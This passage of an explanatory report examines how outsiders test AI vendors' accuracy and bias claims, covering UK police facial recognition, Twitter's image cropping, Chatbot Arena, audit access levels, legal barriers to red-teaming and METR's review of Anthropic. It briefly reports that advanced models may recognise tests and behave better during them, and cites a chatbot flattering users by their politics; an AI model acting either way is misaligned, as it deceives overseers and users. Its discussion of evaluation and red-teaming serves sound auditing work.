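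The Home Office had some warning before it commissioned the test. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, that the department's own tests in 2022 had found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. Jones (2026), a Home Office minister, said in a parliamentary answer, *Police*, that the laboratory shared its initial findings with the department in March 2024. Wilding and Boffey found from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

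The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned possible matches from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had reduced bias by race, age and sex, but said it harmed operations too much. According to Jones, ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal.

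If the laboratory's error rates held in real searches and the higher threshold was no more than 0.90, nearly all the lost leads would have been false. The software would still have found about 92 percent of the suspects who were in the database. Since only 14 percent of searches returned anyone, at most about 15 percent could have been for people in the database. Of the 42 leads lost per hundred searches, only about one would then have been a true match. But police pictures are often worse than the volunteers' photographs, and the laboratory warned that poorer images can shift the scores enough to require a different threshold. The forces may therefore have lost many more true matches. To find out, they would have had to check how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person.

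The forces' preference is easy to understand even if most of those leads were false. An extra name takes an investigator some time to check and might solve a case. Most of the harm from a wrong name falls on the person it belongs to, who has no say in the settings. A buyer can learn of a fault from a test and still not care about it, and in this case the people most likely to object did not know about it. The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, about 20 months after it first saw them. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

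The Home Office's summary said that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also said that, at the threshold police used, the software found the true match in over 99 percent of searches where one existed. The laboratory's table shows that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which are the ones with large differences between groups. The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

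Officials defended the tool by saying that trained people check every match. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned by mistake. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design". A year later the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and needed further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

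The Home Office ran bidders' algorithms in its own test environment before buying, and chose a replacement from the French company Idemia partly on the results. The laboratory then tested the new algorithm and found settings at which it was accurate and showed no significant difference between groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). In December 2025 the department expected to try the algorithm in operation early in 2026. By November 2026 it was promising, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), that forces could adopt it "from next year".

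That announcement calls the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The laboratory's finding applies to particular settings, and the earlier summary says the police can consider changing the settings nationally as a matter of operational policy. If forces again find that a fairer threshold gives them too few leads, they could face the same choice as in 2024. The government now plans a regulator for police use of such technology, which might make that choice harder to keep secret.

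### Individual users

Ordinary users rarely have a test set or a budget, but there are many of them and they use products in ways developers did not plan for. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how users notice something odd, compare experiences and test their explanations together, often on social media. One example is Twitter's image cropping.

Twitter used to crop tall photographs in its feed with a model that predicted where people would look first. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white university employee in Canada, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague to show that the video-call program Zoom was erasing his colleague's head. He then noticed that Twitter's preview showed only him. Other users posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and swapped the positions to see which face the preview kept.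 Twitter replied that it had tested the model before release and found no evidence of racial or gender bias, but agreed that the examples called for more analysis.

The users had made a crude version of a paired test. People shared striking results and seldom dull ones, so nobody could tell from the posts how often the crop favoured white faces. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a later study by Twitter's researchers, tested many pairs of photographs and found a difference from equal treatment of 4 percent in favour of white people over Black people, and of 8 percent in favour of women over men. The bias was much smaller than the viral pictures suggested. Twitter concluded that users should decide how their own pictures appear, and in May 2021 it began showing most photographs uncropped on its phone apps.

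Companies can seek this kind of help deliberately through a bias bounty, in which they invite people to look for unfair behaviour in a system and pay for the best findings, as software firms have long done for security flaws. Twitter ran one on the cropping model in August 2021, after publishing the code. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the first prize of $3,500. He generated artificial faces and altered them gradually to see which changes made the model rate them as more eye-catching. Making a face slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned or more stereotypically feminine tended to raise its score. Other entrants found that the model tended to crop out people with white hair and favoured Latin script over Arabic. Twitter's own study had concentrated on race and gender, so the entrants widened the search considerably for little money.

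However, the company that runs a bounty chooses the system, the rules and the judges, and it can end the bounty at any time. Twitter dismissed most of the team behind this bounty in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

Users also have trouble finding faults that show up only when many people's results are compared. Anyone could upload a photograph and see how Twitter cropped it, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring program sees only her own result. She doesn't know how the program scored other applicants, and may not know that a program was involved.

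### Competitors

A rival company has the engineers and money to test a vendor's claims properly and a strong motive to find errors, and it reads the vendor's advertising more closely than most customers do. In February 2025 xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a set of competition mathematics problems. OpenAI employees soon pointed out that the chart omitted o3-mini-high's score under the method that gave Grok its highest scores, Kyle Wiggers reported in TechCrunch. That method lets a model try each problem 64 times and takes its most common answer. On first attempts, both Grok models scored lower than o3-mini-high. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts of its own.

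Both complaints were useful to readers, although each came from someone with an interest in the answer. A competitor's test deserves the same suspicion as a vendor's, since the competitor picks the questions and can choose not to report the ones it loses. It also has no reason to publicise a fault that its own product shares. For example, if every AI-text detector falsely accused the same group of students, no detector company would gain by reporting it.

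In the United States, a company can take its complaint to the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body run by the non-profit BBB National Programs. The challenger pays a fee and identifies the claims it disputes. The advertiser must then show that it had a reasonable basis for them, so the challenger need not prove that the product fails. Taking part is voluntary, and the division can only recommend that an advertiser change or drop a claim. But if the advertiser refuses to take part or ignores the recommendation, the division can refer the matter to the FTC or another public enforcer.

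The division also opens cases itself, as it did in 2025 with Microsoft's advertising for its AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft had said that 67, 70 and 75 percent of users reported being more productive after successive periods of use. The division found that the study behind these figures measured whether people felt more productive, which did not support a claim that they were. It recommended that Microsoft drop or modify the claim. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would comply. The division reached this result by comparing the advertisement with the evidence, without having to run Copilot. This method works well when a vendor's evidence is weak, but less well when the vendor has a credible study whose findings are wrong.

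A competitor can also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which covers false advertising too. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must allege an injury to its sales or commercial reputation, and that the false statement must have been the proximate cause. Customers who bought a bad product cannot sue under this provision, and neither can an academic who tested it. In general, the plaintiff must show that:

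- the advertiser made a false or misleading statement of fact about a product in commercial advertising;
- the statement deceived, or was likely to deceive, a substantial part of its audience;
- it was likely to affect what people bought;
- the advertised goods or services were in interstate commerce; and
- the statement injured the plaintiff or was likely to.

Courts generally presume that a literally false statement deceives people. If a statement is true but misleading, the plaintiff usually needs a survey or other evidence of how customers understood it. Vague boasts such as "the smartest assistant" are usually lawful, because no reasonable buyer relies on them as facts.

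What a rival must prove when it sues over an advertisement depends on the wording. If a company advertises its AI-text detector as "98 percent accurate", the rival must prove the figure false, probably by running its own test. Showing that the company had no good evidence isn't enough. If the advertisement says "tests prove 98 percent accuracy", the rival can also win by showing that the tests do not establish that figure, as a federal appeals court explained in *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992). A vendor that cites a benchmark in its advertising may therefore be easier to sue than one that only states a number.

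In a lawsuit, a court can order the vendor to hand over internal test results that no other outsider sees. The public may never see them, though, since courts often keep commercial secrets confidential and many cases settle. Suing is also slow and expensive, and an AI product may have changed several times before a judge decides whether an old advertisement was true. A rival will usually sue only if it is losing sales.

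### Leaderboards based on votes

Many questions put to chatbots have no single correct answer, which makes it hard to build a labelled benchmark for them. Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, helped start in 2023, ranks models by users' votes instead. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of the votes is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), ignoring ties. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the votes, and a 10-point lead about 51 percent, so models with similar ratings are hard to tell apart. Vendors still advertised high rankings, and the site became one of the best-known rankings in the industry.

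*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed how large vendors could gain an advantage on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The site let developers test models privately before release and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

Testing many variants can raise a published score in two ways. The first is by luck. If a vendor tests 27 equally good variants, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points above that variant's true rating on average. New votes after release would correct this if the site discarded the old ones. To see how much chance mattered, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names, and the two ratings differed by 17 points. The second gain lasts longer, because if the variants really differ, the vendor learns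 which style of answer the site's voters like and can release the variant that uses it. Voters may prefer that style for its length or friendliness rather than its accuracy.

The paper also found that big vendors received far more data from the site. It estimated that OpenAI got 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7 percent. The data is valuable because vendors can train on users' questions. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 112 percent. The site had also quietly stopped, or nearly stopped, showing voters 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

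LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that it had published its policy on private testing more than a year earlier and that any developer could submit models. It argued that private tests help developers find out what people prefer, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made little sense. It put the share of open models at 40.9 percent and said the paper's count had left some out. It also noted that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the 112 percent gain was not a gain in human votes. That last objection is fair, and the experiment shows only that such data can help a great deal on similar questions. The reply about equal access is weaker, because a company that can afford to build 27 variants benefits more from unlimited testing than one that can afford two.

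Several of the paper's authors, including its lead author, worked at Cohere, which sells language models and competes with the companies that did best on the site. Cohere therefore had a motive to criticise the ranking, but as a developer it could also submit models privately and see the results. An academic without a model to enter could not easily have run the test with identical copies.

The paper recommended that LMArena publish every private result, limit the number of variants and show models to voters more evenly. LMArena rejected the first recommendation but said it would change how it chose models for comparison. Earlier that spring, it had tightened its rules after Meta promoted the score of a Llama 4 version that differed from the one it released. LMArena has since become a company with $100 million in initial funding and sells evaluation services to developers, so some of the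 vendors it ranks can also be its customers. Its ratings still come from users' votes.

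## What access do outside testers need, and what stops them?

Singh and colleagues could probe Chatbot Arena because Cohere had models to enter, and the Michigan researchers could test Epic's sepsis model because their hospital had bought it. Most outsiders have less access. How much they can check depends on how much of a product they can see, which the vendor usually decides.

### Levels of access

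*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability a language model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access gives the tester the whole model, including its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. The tester can also retrain the model and see what changes. "Outside-the-box" access covers resources beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code, documents and help from the staff who built it.

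| Access | What the tester gets | Claims it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Accuracy, error rates by group, rank against rivals |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as confidence scores | An accuracy figure that leaves out low-confidence answers |
| White-box | The whole model, with freedom to retrain it | That the model ignores race, or that a certain fault is very unlikely |
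| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, staff | The size and source of the training data, or how the vendor arrived at its accuracy figure |

Final answers alone are not enough to check some claims, such as IBM's 3.5 percent error rate, which left out the less confident answers. Some vendors show confidence scores to every customer.

One kind of access does not provide the others. A person with a complete copy of IntelliVision's model would still struggle to tell whether it had learned from millions of faces or from 100,000. Someone with the training images could find out without ever running the software.

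### What black-box tests can and cannot show

Black-box access is often enough to test a simple accuracy claim. Buolamwini and Gebru used only this when they tested gender classifiers. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) also accepts that outsiders can make some evaluations without the vendor's help. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum any informative audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. Black-box testing works on any model, whatever its internals, and testers can try new inputs as well as study old results.

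Black-box access also suits checking what vendors advertise. Many AI products combine a model with filters that block some inputs and outputs. Customers get the model and the filters together, so testing them together is the right way to find out whether the product does what the vendor promised. Casper and colleagues count it as a drawback that a black-box tester cannot study the filters separately, which is a drawback for an engineer looking for the cause of a fault.

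Black-box tests alone can miss rare failures, because testers can't try every possible input and have to guess which ones matter. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000 because of an odd phrase in the résumé. A tester who submits 1,000 random résumés has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the error at least once (1 − 0.9999^1000), and would need to submit about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. With white-box access, the tester can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the tool fail.

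Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box tests can show that a fault exists but cannot guarantee its absence. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box tester can only produce many conversations and look for signs of this. A tester with white-box access can train a simple classifier on the chatbot's internal activity to see whether it can tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot does not treat them differently. This still isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed, and Casper and colleagues describe such methods as imperfect.

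These limits matter more for some claims than others. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 barely affects whether a product is "95 percent accurate", but it could refute "zero bias" if it always affects the same group. A vendor that knows the test cases can also adjust its product to pass them without fixing the underlying fault, which is a problem for accuracy claims too.

Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and has an interest in getting more access to them. Apollo Research (2026) has since also argued that outside evaluators need to look inside models, because some advanced models can tell a test from real use and may behave better during the test. This argument applies more to general-purpose language models than to simple tools such as gender classifiers, which cannot recognise a test, although their makers might.

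Vendors have reasons to prefer black-box testing. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about verifying performance, but source code and training data can reveal how a fault arose and whether the vendor knew about it.

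Companies also worry that testers will leak secrets. Casper and colleagues describe several precautions. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let testers run their analyses remotely. It can let them develop their tests on a mock model, then run those tests on the real one. Or it can host them in a secure room, much as nuclear sites admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Contracts and professional rules can punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing. They argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

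Testers also need to keep their test sets private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If a tester sends its questions to a vendor's servers, the vendor could save them and train its next model on them. A good score in the next round would then be weak evidence of how well the model answers new questions.

### Price and refusals to sell

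Even black-box testing requires access to the product. Anyone can open an account with a popular chatbot, but legal research tools, hospital software and police face search are available only to organisations that sign a contract, so a vendor can keep testers out by refusing them as customers. The Stanford researchers say Thomson Reuters at first refused them access to its Westlaw assistant. Without the access they eventually got, they could not have measured how often it made errors.

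For most software, the labour of checking the output is a bigger obstacle to testers than the price. If an AI-text detector charges ten cents an essay, testing it on 30,000 essays costs $3,000. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to check each answer from a legal research tool, checking three tools' answers to 200 questions takes 200 hours.

Some AI developers offer researchers free or subsidised use. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, welcome these programmes but object that the companies choose who gets in. They report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and that some applicants never hear back. A company can therefore exclude its critics without openly rejecting them.

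### Contracts that forbid testing

Software vendors restricted the publication of test results long before current AI products existed. In 1983 David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a comparison of database programs in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other vendors adopted similar terms, which people in the industry still call DeWitt clauses.

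American law limits these clauses in some settings. In 2003 a New York court barred Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, from using a clause that prohibited unapproved reviews and benchmark results, because the wording misled customers about their rights. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments of what they bought. It does not cover negotiated contracts, which large institutions often use to buy software. A federal rule under the 21st Century Cures Act bars makers of certified health record software from restricting what customers say about unsafe conditions, among other subjects. That rule does not cover software for hiring or policing.

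AI developers' terms often restrict what users may ask a model to do. When Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven companies' policies in early 2024, they found that the terms forbade many of the methods researchers used to find faults, such as getting around a model's safety rules. Such terms hinder bias tests more than accuracy tests. Asking a chatbot 1,000 routine questions and marking the answers looks like ordinary use, but a tester who wants to learn whether the chatbot insults some ethnic groups more readily than others may have to ask for abusive text that the vendor's policy prohibits.

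### Account bans

A vendor can enforce its terms without going to court by closing the tester's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. In the one case they describe, the artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so he lost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts.

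Southen is one of the paper's authors, and the other cases are anonymous. Much of the evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who decided not to do such research, so it cannot show how common bans are or how many tests the fear of them has prevented. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

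Even an occasional ban can deter researchers who need the same account for their other work. Many therefore tested Meta's Llama models, whose weights they could download and run on their own computers, where no company could revoke their access. This makes sense for each researcher, but it directs scrutiny towards the most open developers.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-misuse law, lets companies sue and prosecutors charge people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. If breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorised access, a researcher could face prosecution for opening an account under a false name to test for discrimination. Academics who planned to test job sites with fake profiles took this question to a federal court in Washington, which held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that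 breaking a public website's terms of service does not by itself violate the Act.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act nationwide a year later. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for his job. The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that using permitted access for a bad purpose is not enough. It left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits, or whether it takes a technical barrier such as a password.

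A tester who pays for an account and asks ordinary questions therefore runs little risk under the Act. The risk grows once the vendor tells the tester to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the Act by continuing to use Facebook after a letter withdrew its permission. The same court decided in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting profiles anyone can view without logging in probably does not break the Act. This helps AI testers less, because most AI products require an account. hiQ still lost because the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case then settled.

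Vendors may find it hard to win large sums from a critic for breach of contract. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over reports about hate speech on the platform, seeking compensation for lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had said. X appealed. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and a university's lawyers may still advise against a study that could lead to a lawsuit, even one they expect to win.

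The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition covers testing for security flaws, so it may not cover tests for bias. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so it does not stop a company from suing.

Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a tester who evades a model's safeguards might violate it. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and someone petitioned in 2023 for one covering research into bias in generative AI. The government refused the exemption in October 2024, largely because it found that the researchers' problems came from the companies' terms and account bans rather than from section 1201. That reasoning may help a tester sued by a vendor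 under the section, but the refusal left researchers dependent on the companies' permission. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies give this permission in advance, through two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It treats their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under section 1201, and waives any terms of use that would forbid the research. Under a technical safe harbour, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers an appeal, and restores accounts it closed by mistake.

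In return, researchers would have to report vulnerabilities promptly, avoid harming users or taking their data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Clear rules would also help with publication, because researchers who are unsure what they may release sometimes share findings only with close contacts. However, a 90-day delay is harder to justify for accuracy and bias tests. Reporting that a detector wrongly flags students from one group wouldn't help criminals, and schools may keep using the detector during the delay.

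One objection to protecting outside testers is that people who want to misuse a model could call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards. That works for lawsuits, but a company has to decide whether to block an account while it is still in use. For these decisions, they suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or giving suspended users an independent appeal. Advance approval could exclude critics if the company picks only friendly partners. A company's promise not to sue researchers or block their accounts would not protect them from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

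In March 2024 several large developers had safe harbours, but most covered only traditional security flaws, such as those that let someone break into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, so their promises were easy to withdraw. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous.

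Since then the European Union has published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. The promise concerns severe "systemic" risks, so it does little for a researcher who checks a résumé screener for bias. American states have not protected such researchers either. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills on frontier AI and found that none had a safe harbour even for security researchers who use AI in their work. Those researchers are a different group from the people who test AI products.

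### Access on the vendor's terms

Vendors can also invite outside testers in, under arrangements that vary widely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. The European code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means.

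METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the deepest recent examples of outside access. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The subject is far from accuracy and bias, but a test of either could use the same terms of access.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team interviewed company staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Markus Brinsa, who runs a consultancy, adds in *Twice as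 Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic could decline individual requests but showed METR more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it had no black-box access to them and relied on documents and staff.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The benchmark data gave an estimate of 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

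METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

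No one outside the company could have learned the 1.97 figure from the public report. The report's wording was literally true, as "95 percent accurate" was true of the hypothetical essay detector, but in both cases an outsider needs the underlying numbers to see what the wording conceals.

Readers of METR's assessment had a similar problem. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say where it had relied on redacted material, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgment more than was ideal. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made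 the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

That defence is plausible, since a description of how one company sped up its research could help its rivals do the same. But an outsider cannot tell whether it justifies each redaction, and a company could use the same power to hide embarrassing evidence. In October, Anthropic announced narrower terms for six METR staff, who now have company laptops and office space. According to Dmytro Sizov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site Internetua, Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Model design is a broad category, though, and could cover much of what readers would want to see.

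Working inside a company also raises doubts about independence. Even an unpaid auditor has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be invited back. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its access at will, and that the two organisations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

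This does not seem to have silenced METR. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It also judged that the report's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, though METR accepted that conclusion on other evidence. These criticisms are evidence against the charge that METR merely endorses what it sees. However, a company that tolerates criticism of its reasoning can still revoke access when a finding threatens its sales.

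The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the wider objection. The public learns nothing about a product from a promise of access until evaluators publish something that others can assess. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, made a similar argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), about six weeks before the redacted assessment appeared. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice when an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly. The assessment of Anthropic fell short of that standard, mostly for reasons outside METR's control. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI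 Tools* (2026).

Governments can also interfere with voluntary access, so an evaluator that depends on goodwill can lose its access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, but had reversed that request by October 2026, according to a *Telegraph* story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

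Access to check accuracy and bias claims should be easier to arrange. A table of errors by group would be little help in building a competing product, so a vendor that redacts one has a weaker excuse than Anthropic had. Access is harder to arrange for the test data, which may contain patients' records or customers' faces, and for the training data, which a vendor may have spent a lot to collect. An evaluator could inspect both in private and publish the error counts, with enough detail about its method for a hospital or police force to repeat the test on its own records.

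## When can an outside test result be trusted?

The easiest question for an outside tester is whether a product does what its vendor said. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) calls this claim validation and notes that it is easier to settle with a yes or no than broader kinds of evaluation. But testers can get the answer wrong by trying too few cases, counting errors in a misleading way, using cases unlike those the product handles in practice, or making simple mistakes. Readers can catch many of these problems with basic arithmetic.

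### Sample size

Suppose a vendor advertises an AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate. A tester runs it on 200 texts and finds 10 errors. If the claim were true, the tester would expect about 4, but bad luck could produce more. When each case has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of exactly k errors in n cases is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. With n = 200 and p = 0.02, the chances of 10 errors, 11 errors and so on add up to 0.7 percent. The tester can reasonably reject the claim, at least for texts like those in the test.

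Now suppose 40 of the texts came from students writing in a second language, and the tool got 2 of these wrong. The error rate is 5 percent again, but the evidence is much weaker.

| | All texts | Second-language students |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 40 |
| Errors | 10 | 2 |
| Error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of at least this many errors if the tool is 98% accurate | 0.7% | 19% |
| 95% confidence interval for the true error rate | 2.7% to 9.0% | 1.4% to 16.5% |

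A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. The interval for the second-language students includes both the advertised 2 percent and 15 percent, so neither the tester nor the vendor can say whether the claim is true for these students.

Testers therefore tend to miss faults that affect a group with few cases, so a benchmark can be large overall and still too small to check a claim about fairness. If the true error rate for these students were 5 percent, a tester with 40 cases would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding the three or more errors needed to cast serious doubt on the claim. For a nearly 90 percent chance of catching the fault, the tester would need about 300 cases from that group alone.

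The usual formula for error bars makes small tests look more precise than they are. It adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) from the observed error rate r, where n is the number of cases. For 2 errors in 40 cases, this gives a range from −1.8 to 11.8 percent, although no error rate can be negative. If the tester finds no errors, the range has no width, as if 40 clean cases had proved the product perfect. In *Position*, a paper on small benchmarks, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which the table uses. It also advises testers to judge the precision of each part of a benchmark from that part's results alone.

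A tester who finds no errors in n cases can say with 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below 3/n. This is an upper limit, and the real rate may be far lower. The rule, known as the rule of three, works because the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true error rate, and that chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had reported series of operations with no complications, and said it works for samples of more than 30. Drug safety specialists also apply it to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

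The rule makes some advertised error rates look very hard to prove. Pieces Technologies advertised a rate below 0.001 percent for its hospital documentation software, according to Healthcare Dive. To support that rate, a tester would have to check about 300,000 cases and find no errors. At five minutes per case, a clinician would need 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work. A single error would raise the requirement to about 474,000 cases.

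All these calculations assume that each test case is independent of the others, which is often untrue. The police face search described earlier returned no false matches for Black women at its strictest threshold, but all of those searches used photographs of the same 60 volunteers. If the software wrongly matches one picture of a woman, it will probably wrongly match other pictures of her, so ten searches for one woman provide less evidence than ten searches for ten women. If we apply the rule of three to women instead of searches, the software could still wrongly match up to 5 percent of Black women at that threshold. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in reading tests with several questions about one passage.

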